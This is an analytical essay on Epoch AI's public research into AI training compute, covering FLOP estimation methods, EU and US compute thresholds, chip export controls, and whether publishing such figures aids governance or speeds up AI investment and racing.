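# Public Research on AI Compute Trends: Its Value to Governance and Its Use by Investors

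## What compute trend research is and what the argument for it claims

Compute trend research measures how much computation companies use to train AI models, what the training costs, how many specialised chips exist, who owns them and how much electricity they use. Researchers publish these figures, project the trends and relate them to what the models can do. Much of the work comes from one nonprofit, Epoch AI.

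The central quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Our World in Data (2025) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers handle fractions. A petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP, and the largest training runs of 2025 took more than 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred billion petaFLOP.

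*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that the general performance of such models improves predictably as developers apply more compute. People outside the companies therefore care about training compute because it roughly indicates a model's capability before anyone has tested it. Governments have built two kinds of rule around it. A compute threshold applies legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute; the EU's AI Act, for example, uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". An export control requires a licence to send listed chips, equipment or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) abroad. Defenders of trend research say that rules like these depend on it, while critics say that it mostly speeds up the AI development the rules are meant to manage.

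### How to estimate a training run

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training feeds it text in fragments called tokens (about four characters of English each, in the case of Meta's Llama 3) and adjusts the parameters, batch after batch, so that the model predicts the next token better. If the developer discloses the number of parameters and the number of tokens, the estimate takes one line:

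training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Learning from the error takes about four more, because the procedure must calculate both how each layer's parameters should change and what error to pass back to the layer before. Each of those calculations takes roughly as much arithmetic as the prediction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* derives the rule this way and calls it a heuristic. The rule is inaccurate for some designs, such as image networks that use the same parameters many times over.

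Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is a convenient example, because Meta disclosed so much about it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's own technical paper, the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is also the figure that Meta reports. Mixture-of-experts models need one adjustment. Such a model sends each token through only some of its parameters, and so analysts count only the active ones, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does when it compares open models.

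Several of the leading developers now publish neither number. The second method starts from the hardware instead:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database, gives 30–50% as the usual range for large runs. The shortfall is mostly due to time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

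Llama 3.1 can be used to check one method against the other. NVIDIA puts the peak speed of its H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second in the number format for which Meta reports its utilisation. In the main phase of training, Meta ran 16,384 of these chips together and got about 400 trillion operations per second from each, roughly 41% of the peak. Meta put the total chip-time at 30.84 million H100-hours. At 400 trillion operations per second, that comes to about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 17% more than the count from parameters and tokens, which is excellent agreement for most purposes. Breakdowns probably account for part of the difference, since idle chips still add to the total hours, and Meta's log of interruptions has 148 entries for faulty chips alone.

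The agreement is worse when the analyst has to guess the inputs. OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4.5 or of its training data. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that the final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges imply about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the high ends about 5.6 × 10^26.

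When little is known even about the hardware, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then uses that curve to infer the compute of other models from their scores. When Epoch tested the method by hiding known values and estimating them, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 2.6 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1, which is reasonably close, but more than four times the true figure for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model. The same page, from mid-2025, put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, about half the low end of the range implied by the chip estimate.

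Epoch therefore attaches a confidence grade to each record. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of about 31, each with 90% probability. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Taken literally, that grade implies a range from below 10^24 to above 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The trend across hundreds of models can be much more certain than a single estimate because errors in individual records partly cancel, though they cancel less if they tend to err in the same direction.

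### Who produces the figures

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models. Its members set it up as an organisation after publishing a paper in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, told Daniel Filan in the AXRP podcast episode *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) that the project came out of his frustration at finding, while writing a doctorate on AI, that almost nobody had studied its inputs systematically. The main exception was a 2018 OpenAI post, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months.

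In 2022, Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* revised that number, using about ten times as much data to find a doubling time closer to six months. Doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by more than 11 each year, while doubling every six months multiplies it by 4. Over three years, training runs would grow about 1,500 times larger on OpenAI's trend and 64 times larger on Epoch's. Epoch now estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The largest training run it knows of is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

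The models database was the first of Epoch AI's datasets. It now covers more than 3,700 systems going back to 1950, with training compute, parameters, data, cost and hardware wherever Epoch can find or estimate them. The other datasets Epoch lists are about hardware, and cover the specifications and prices of more than 170 types of AI chip, chip sales by manufacturer, and over 500 large computing clusters. Epoch also tracks individual data centres, using satellite images and building permits. Another dataset tracks who owns the chips. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute. A dataset on who uses the chips, added in September 2026, estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

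Chips differ so much in speed that these datasets convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. For example, the chip designer Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch counts them as 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 H100s per TPU.

All of this is free to copy, and other institutions do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, bases its opening chapter on a February 2026 snapshot of Epoch's models database, including its counts of notable models released in 2025 (50 from the United States, 30 from China). Our World in Data has a page on training computation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses Epoch's notable models as its main dataset to forecast how many models will pass 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP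 in each year up to 2028. A regulator would want that forecast before choosing between the two thresholds.

### Telling use from influence

Filan said that information matters when it changes a decision, and asked Sevilla whose decisions Epoch changes. Sevilla pointed to policymaking. He said that governments want to regulate AI and can use compute to do so, because they can measure it and restrict access to it, but that someone has to set the level at which requirements begin. His example was the 2023 US executive order, which placed extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. He did not know how the drafters chose that number, but he had "a big suspicion" that they had looked at Epoch's data and picked a level that no model had yet reached and that companies would plausibly attempt within a year.

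Official reliance on trend data can be sorted into three grades: suspected influence, documented influence, and a footnote in a government report.

- Citation means that the data serve as background. A ministry prints a chart of rising training compute in the introduction to a strategy that it would have adopted anyway.
- Calibration means that the data moved a number. Drafters raise a proposed threshold after a forecast shows that it would soon cover dozens of companies instead of five.
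- Design means that nobody could have written the rule without the data. A law that covers every model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date needs someone to keep track of the largest run.

The last example is a frontier-relative threshold, which moves as the frontier moves. Epoch AI already uses one for its own purposes, defining a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out. If Sevilla guessed right, the executive order is an example of calibration.

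Investors read this research too. Spillover is the help that research published for one purpose gives to people who build or fund more powerful AI. For example, a 2025 report for investors by BOND, a venture capital firm, charts training compute growing by 360% a year and credits Epoch for the data. A chart in an investor's slides shows as little about influence as a chart in a ministry's introduction. Both uses should be judged by their counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with the research and what would have happened without it. If the firms that read BOND's report would have invested the same sums anyway, the spillover is real but has no counterfactual effect.

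### The defence and the objection

The case for publishing compute trends, set out in full, rests on five premises.

1. Some rules need these figures. A compute threshold has to sit at some number, and whoever picks it has to know which models fall on either side, now and in a few years. Controls on chip exports need some measure of what the chips can do and how many of them each country has.
2. Officials' use of the figures changed decisions. This is a claim about calibration or design, and any quantity of citations would leave it unproved.
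3. Confidential data would not serve as well. Governments could order companies to report their compute in private, so the defence has to show that publication adds something, such as scrutiny by outsiders or access for governments with no power over the companies.
4. Investors would have spent nearly as much anyway. AI companies know their own compute and had enormous commercial reasons to scale up before anyone charted the trend.
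5. Any acceleration costs less than the governance gains. Even if the research brings some investment forward, the better rules are worth more than the lost time.

The argument is weakened in different ways depending on which premise is false. If officials did nothing more than cite the figures, the research would have no governance benefit to outweigh even a small harm. If private reporting would work as well, the benefit may be large, but it can't be credited to publication. Evidence that the research did move investors would be less damaging on its own, but the argument would then depend entirely on the final premise, which compares the benefit of better rules with the harm of lost time. That premise is the hardest to test because the two have no common unit.

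Critics raise the racing objection, that public compute figures mainly help rivals see who is ahead and how much to spend to catch up. A company or government that can't tell how far behind it is may spend too little or decide not to compete, and good public estimates remove that doubt for everyone at once. The November 2026 entries in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* include an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and another that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. A planner in Beijing can read the Huawei estimate as a shortfall to make up, and an OpenAI board member can read the spending comparison as a reason to raise more money. Research on bottlenecks helps rivals even more, because builders can use a study of whether power or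 chips will run short to decide what to buy early. Governance needs far less than Epoch publishes. A legislature that sets a threshold can manage with one good number every few years and will take years to act on it, while a company can act on a new estimate within the quarter. On this view, even heavy official use would not justify the research, because the people who can use the figures fastest are the ones the rules are supposed to slow down.

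## How compute thresholds depend on trend data

A compute threshold is harder to set than to apply. The people who set it need to know how much training compute companies across the industry use. Once it is in law, a company can calculate its own training compute and check whether it is above the threshold, without help from Epoch AI or anyone else.

### The thresholds in law

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP carries the heaviest duties. Once a general-purpose model's cumulative training compute passes it, the European Commission presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross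 the threshold. That can be before training starts, since companies book their chips in advance. The provider reports the compute to two significant figures, and the Commission accepts an error of 30%. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that will evaluate the models has 36 people.

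A second EU threshold determines which models count as general-purpose at all, and its history is better documented. The Act gives no compute figure for this, but a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) mentions models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data". The Commission had to turn that description into a number of FLOP. In April 2025 the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed 10^22, based on four unnamed models trained with between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. By July the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^23, explaining that some of the earlier examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it now considered unrepresentative. Its new list has eight models, trained with between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The geometric mean of the examples rose nearly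 sevenfold, from about 2.7 × 10^22 to 1.8 × 10^23.

The new list also shows how much data developers now use for small models. One entry has only 600 million parameters, fewer than the recital asks for, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

That puts the model above the threshold. A model in the April draft with almost twice as many parameters was trained on 3 trillion tokens, using 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

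This is a clear case of calibration, since evidence about real training runs changed a legal number by a factor of ten in three months. It's much weaker evidence for the value of Epoch's work, because an official could do the calculations in the Commission's annex with a spreadsheet in an afternoon. The annex starts from parameter and token counts, or from the chip-hours on a model card (the information sheet a developer publishes with a model), and applies the same two formulas that Epoch uses.

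Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit drops to a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the Llama model would therefore take on the duties only if it didn't know the original's compute and couldn't estimate it. An outside estimate of the original model's compute could thus change the modifying company's legal position, although the Commission accepts that few modifications are currently this large.

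The United States no longer has a federal compute threshold of this kind. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. The next administration revoked it on its first day in office, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026). President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 restores a form of review, but it is voluntary and selects models by capability. Under the order, agencies must develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and use it to decide which models are "covered frontier models", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Another law firm's summary, Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive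 Order*, contrasts this approach with the government's earlier use of compute thresholds.

State laws still use the 10^26 threshold. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and imposes its heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same compute threshold.

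The EU has discussed changing its compute threshold for more than a year. In July 2025 Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist with the regulatory news service MLex, reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans to update the 10^25 figure. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can make the change through a delegated act (a kind of secondary legislation) without reopening the AI Act. By April 2026 it had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The National Law Review reported that the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mostly to postpone its rules on high-risk systems, but kept the provisions on general-purpose models on their original timetable. Enforcement of those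 provisions apparently began in August with the threshold still at its 2023 figure.

### What it takes to choose a number

Suppose that a legislature is choosing a threshold and the largest known training run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is one fiftieth of that run, and a threshold of 10^26 would be one fifth. The legislature can use the growth rate of frontier compute to convert these ratios into years. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, it takes about 2.4 years to grow fiftyfold (ln 50 / ln 5). Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the EU's threshold corresponds to the frontier of early 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4.

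The legislature also needs to know how many models a threshold would cover, because that number determines how many staff the regulator has to hire. A threshold set at one fiftieth of the frontier's training compute might cover six models or sixty. In April 2025, Epoch's data showed roughly 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two with more than 10^26.

A count for today isn't enough, because legislation is slow. About 32 months passed between the political agreement on the AI Act and the first day on which the Commission could fine anyone under its rules for general-purpose models. At fivefold growth a year, the frontier moves by a factor of about 70 in that time. (The largest run Epoch knows of is only about ten times the size of Gemini Ultra, the largest of 2023. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have disclosed too little about their biggest recent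 runs for anyone to estimate them.)

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning tried to supply the missing forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They fitted their model to 296 entries in Epoch's dataset from 2017 to 2023, leaving out 2024 because its entries were probably incomplete. The calculation starts with the total compute used for AI worldwide. Epoch's records implied that this total grows 6.3 times a year, while a separate analysis of chip supply implied 3.4. Kumar and Manning gave the second figure three times as much weight, which they acknowledge is subjective, and got about 4.1. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. The rest would go to running models for users and to experiments.

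The last step is to divide the training compute among models of different sizes, and the historical data on this split are surprisingly regular. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and 8.6% went to the next tenfold band below. Each band generally received between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute in total as the band below it. The share of the single largest run is far less regular (46% for GPT-3 in 2020, 15% for Google's Minerva in 2022), so Kumar and Manning drew it at random from a range, repeated the calculation many times and counted the models above each threshold.

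| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| One tenth of the largest run to date | | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 a year |

The frontier-relative count doesn't depend on how fast total compute grows, as long as the largest run grows at the same rate. The number of models in the top tenfold band is roughly the compute used in that band divided by the average compute per model. If total compute and the largest run both quadruple, so do both of these quantities, and the count stays the same. With a fixed threshold, a larger share of models exceeds it each year, and Kumar and Manning expect every year to add more models than the year before.

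Raising a compute threshold once has a limited effect. On the median forecast, a tenfold increase in the EU's line would cut the number of models above it at the end of 2028 by only about half, from 165 to 81. The effect is also temporary. If the frontier grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in 17 months. A line raised from 10^25 to 10^26 when the largest run is 5 × 10^26 would therefore be back at one fiftieth of the frontier 17 months later.

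The number of models matters to a regulator because it affects workload. If the 36 people in the Commission's evaluation unit divided 165 models among themselves, each would have four or five, and at the top of the interval each would have more than eight. Kumar and Manning point out that these aren't forecasts of the unit's caseload. The EU won't regulate models that are available only in China, for example, and the forecast leaves out companies that modify existing models, though the EU may regulate them. Epoch's dataset also includes only "notable" models, those that are expensive, widely used, highly cited, state of the art or historically important. The forecast therefore probably understates the number of models well below the frontier, where the EU's threshold now is.

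A frontier-relative threshold would solve much of the workload problem, but it would depend much more heavily on trend data. A company can't calculate its rivals' compute, so it could not tell from its own records whether the rule covered it. An error in the estimate for the largest run would also shift the threshold for every model by the same factor, whereas under a fixed threshold a mistake about one model affects only that model. If the estimate of 5 × 10^26 is right to within a factor of 3 either way, the correct value for a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26.

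None of the laws above sets its threshold this way, though the EU's comes closer than its use of a fixed number implies. The AI Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission doesn't treat this as a fixed level. A provider whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can contest its classification by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission will then consider how far the model exceeds the threshold and what its compute indicates about how it compares with the most advanced models. A company with a model at 2 × 10^25 would want to point out that the largest known training run is 25 times bigger, and for that it needs someone's estimate of the largest run.

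### Did Epoch's data set the numbers?

Legislators need something like trend data to set a threshold, but they may have got it from anywhere. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, only suspects that Epoch's figures led to the American threshold of 10^26, though some websites state as fact that they led to both this and the EU's 10^25. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), which Sevilla co-wrote for the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, says only that the EU threshold was "likely" set to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. If Sevilla knew that the drafters had used Epoch's database, this study would have been the natural place to mention it.

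The Commission's guidelines explain that compute is used because it is a relevant measure for identifying high-impact capabilities, but they list models to support only the 10^23 threshold, not the 10^25 one.

The evidence that EU drafters used Epoch's data to set their compute threshold is circumstantial. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so drafters who wanted a threshold that covered GPT-4 would have needed either private information from OpenAI or an outside estimate, and Epoch was the obvious outside source. Its estimate, 2.1 × 10^25, is just above the threshold the EU chose. But this is one of Epoch's speculative estimates, so it could not have shown that GPT-4 exceeded the threshold. Drafters who only wanted the right power of ten could have got it from Epoch, a company or an adviser's rough guess.

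Documents show that both Epoch's director and its charts reached the people writing the rules during the Commission's later work on the AI Act. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, with the AI Office, ran a pool of 15 outside experts to advise on the rules for general-purpose models. The study by Erben and colleagues came out of that pool. Its other authors include Lennart Heim, a compute governance researcher, and its opening chapters rely on Epoch's analyses for the growth of training compute and the relation between compute and performance. The pool also commented on the 2025 guidelines, and the Commission acknowledges its input there.

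The effect of the advice is harder to establish. The study mainly recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 "would capture too many models", including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. It said that compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and it proposed a review twice a year. In the guidelines, the Commission instead kept 10^25 and promised to review its approach when necessary. It also let providers choose between the two ways of estimating compute, although the study had recommended that they report both so that a regulator could look for discrepancies.

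The two documents are much closer on what to count. Erben and colleagues recommended including all computation that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters, while allowing specific exclusions. The Commission's annex has the same structure and much the same wording, and its exclusions include failed experiments and safety testing. The experts had been advising the AI Office for months by then, so they likely had some influence on this part of the guidelines, although the Commission doesn't attribute individual passages to anyone. Decisions about what to count can matter as much as the threshold itself. A company whose model is measured at 9 × 10^24 by one method and 1.2 × 10^25 by another has a large stake in which method the regulator adopts.

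This is the best-documented case of Epoch's people influencing a compute threshold, but it supports a smaller claim than the popular one. A specialist who had spent years estimating training runs helped officials define and measure them. The study offers no evidence that the EU would have had a different threshold without him or without Epoch's database.

The advice was also to regulate fewer models. Experts such as Erben and colleagues wanted a higher threshold so that a small staff could concentrate on the systems that matter, while France and Germany wanted one to reduce their companies' compliance work. Both groups can cite a forecast of 165 covered models. Officials may use trend research to narrow a rule's scope, and whether that improves governance depends on whether the models no longer covered are dangerous.

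### The objection that compute is a poor proxy for risk

A compute threshold relies on compute predicting capability and capability predicting risk. Critics think both links are weak and that the first is getting weaker. If they are right, thresholds measure the wrong thing, and the benefit of trend data would be small even if it did determine the thresholds.

The oldest problem with compute thresholds is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. A model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP today can do things that no model trained with that much compute could do in 2023. A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain level of ability should therefore fall over time, while one meant to catch a manageable number of leading models should rise. Erben and colleagues describe both pressures and choose the second purpose. A legislature can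 use trend data to estimate how fast each pressure is growing, but not to decide which purpose to prefer.

The threshold also doesn't count the computation that reasoning models do after training, when people use them. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, works through long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, and its answers improve when it is given more computation. Two models with identical training compute can now perform very differently, depending on how long their operators let them run.

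Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, makes the gap easy to see in numbers. Suppose that a company has a large model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and uses it to write a trillion tokens of training text. It then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on that text plus ten trillion ordinary tokens. The training takes

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (11 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

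Writing the text takes two operations per parameter for each token, which adds another 10^24 operations if the large model uses 500 billion parameters per token. The company must also count these operations if it keeps the text private. The total is then 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the EU's threshold. The Commission's guidelines leave out the 5 × 10^26 operations used to produce the large model, although the small model may have acquired much of the large model's skill.

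In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the standard reply to Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who had argued that year that compute is an unreliable guide to risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but argue that it works as a first filter. In their view, regulators should use the threshold to choose which models to look at, then use evaluations of those models to decide what the developers must do about them.

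A filter has to be cheap to apply and usable early, and compute does well on both counts. A developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model. Because compute tracks cost, small companies rarely reach the threshold. Heim and Koessler agree that direct tests of capability are a better guide to risk, but these are expensive and come late. They would combine the two and suggest also counting users, to catch models that matter because many people rely on them.

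The reply is convincing for harmless models that the threshold catches, but less so for dangerous models that it misses. The developer of a harmless model above 10^25 FLOP has to complete some paperwork and an evaluation, and in the EU it can contest the classification. But a filter that misses a dangerous model has failed at its only purpose, and later evaluations can't correct this, because nobody orders an evaluation of a model that was never flagged. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, but officials first have to notice the model without the threshold's help.

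Heim's advice on what to count changed within a year as the evidence changed. In 2024 he and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the first and largest stage, partly because later stages such as fine-tuning used far less compute. They estimated that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. A year later Heim, Erben, Negele and Sevilla cited an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later stages, and they recommended counting those stages. They added that they would probably have given different recommendations a year before. They still considered compute the best measure available before deployment. The US government evidently decided otherwise in June 2026, at least for cyber risks, when it chose to rely on a benchmark.

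Rough figures are enough to set a threshold that only has to be right to the nearest power of ten. The EU would have made the same choice if the estimate of GPT-4's training compute had been off by a factor of 2, so a more precise estimate would not have improved the law. Critics who say that governance needs far less than Epoch publishes are largely right about thresholds of this kind.

But a poor proxy needs closer monitoring than a good one. Officials can only discover that compute has stopped tracking capability if somebody records both for many models, year after year. The reviews that Erben and colleagues recommend would look at how many models exceed the threshold, how much recent models have improved and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. Trend researchers publish figures on all of these. If regulators mainly use the data to check whether a threshold is out of date,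 the research becomes more valuable as compute becomes a worse proxy for capability.

That benefit exists only if regulators respond. By the summer of 2025, the Commission had a public forecast of the number of models above its threshold, a study from its own science service recommending a tenfold increase, and the legal power to make the change alone. In April 2026, it still had not committed to a change. Officials did revise the lower threshold between April and July 2025, using eight models and two short formulas.

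## How export controls use figures on chips and national gaps

Compute thresholds apply to companies that train large models. Export controls work earlier, by limiting who can get the chips. A government has to decide which chips need a licence and how many of them each country or company may have, then find out whether restricted buyers are getting them anyway.

| Decision | What officials need to know | Where the data come from |
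|---|---|---|
| Which chips need a licence | Speed, area and memory of each chip | Manufacturers' data sheets |
| How many chips a buyer may have | Size of the largest computing clusters, now and in a few years; chips already shipped | Forecasts, company announcements, licence records |
| Whether the controls work | Chips in each country, including smuggled and rented ones | Trade records, satellite images, court cases, intelligence |

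Trend research helps little in choosing which chips to control, because manufacturers publish the specifications. It is more useful for setting quotas and most useful for checking whether the controls work, because smuggling goes unreported.

### Performance limits

US rules rank chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For NVIDIA's H100:

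989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Since late 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for China. Chips that fit a lot of performance into a small area need one at lower TPP values. An exporter can work out from the data sheet whether a chip needs a licence, and Epoch AI's list of chip specifications mostly collects numbers that manufacturers have already published.

Outside analysis can still show that a limit is based on the wrong measure. NVIDIA developed the H20 to comply with the earlier controls, as Epoch AI recounts in a study of smuggling, and the chip sold well in China. In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued for controlling it. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, over six times the number of chips in Colossus, then the world's largest cluster. But an H20 does only about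 15% as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so the orders came to roughly 195,000 H100-equivalents, or about as much computing power as Colossus.

But the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, and running a finished model for users often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. For that purpose, the order was equivalent to well over 195,000 H100s, but a limit based on TPP doesn't account for memory. The Commerce Department added a licence requirement for the H20 in April 2025. The timing fits the think tank's campaign but doesn't show that the campaign caused the decision.

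### Quotas in the Framework for AI Diffusion

The most ambitious attempt to limit quantities was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. In the bureau's announcement, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries.

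The rule sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed almost entirely cut off. Everyone else fell in between, including Singapore, Israel and several members of the EU. For this middle tier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) set quotas in TPP, which two law firms' summaries, Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), convert into chips:

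| Buyer in the middle tier | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, without a licence | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| One country | 790 million for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| One country that gives the US security assurances | 1.58 billion for 2025–2027 | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country | about 5.1 billion by 2027 | 320,000 |

Approved companies from allied countries instead faced percentage limits on where they could keep their AI computing power. They could keep no more than 25% outside the allied tier and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

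The bureau could have enforced most of these limits from its own files. It planned to add up the TPP on the licences it granted from January 2025 and post the totals on a public dashboard (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The dashboard would have left out chips shipped before 2025 and those that went to approved companies, so it would not have shown how much compute a country had.

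Choosing the quotas was harder and required trend data. According to another law firm's summary, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the bureau forecast the cluster size developers would need for the most advanced models and set the company caps about 12 months behind that forecast.

The forecast can be inferred from a leaked December 2024 draft, in which the company cap rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in early 2027. That is an eightfold increase in two years, or about 2.8 times a year. Transformer's news article *New AI export controls have leaked* (2025) compared this with Epoch's estimate that training compute had been growing 4.5 times a year. At that rate, the 2027 cap would have been 12.8 billion TPP, or about 810,000 H100s instead of 320,000.

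The two growth rates are compatible because training compute can grow faster than clusters when companies train for longer or get more out of each chip. If clusters grew 2.8 times a year, longer and more efficient runs would have to account for the remaining factor of 1.6.

Epoch's later data allow a rough test of the bureau's forecast. The draft implied that the largest clusters would have about 113,000 H100s in early 2025 and 320,000 a year later. Continuing at that rate gives about 680,000 by November 2026, while growth of 4.5 times a year from the same starting point gives about 1.5 million. Epoch's figures for that month imply that the largest cluster, Colossus 2, had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The bureau's forecast was therefore about 40% too low. That is respectable for this field, but by the end of 2026 a cap based on the forecast would have been much stricter than "12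 months behind". The bureau seems to have expected this kind of error. It set no quotas beyond 2027, partly because of changes in the AI industry, and planned to review later allocations every year.

### The licence for model weights

The Framework also required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. When officials drafted the rule, they believed no such model existed yet, and Perkins Coie put the threshold at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time. Epoch estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 operations, or half the threshold. This match is little evidence of which sources the drafters used, because the 2023 executive order had already set a threshold of 10^26.

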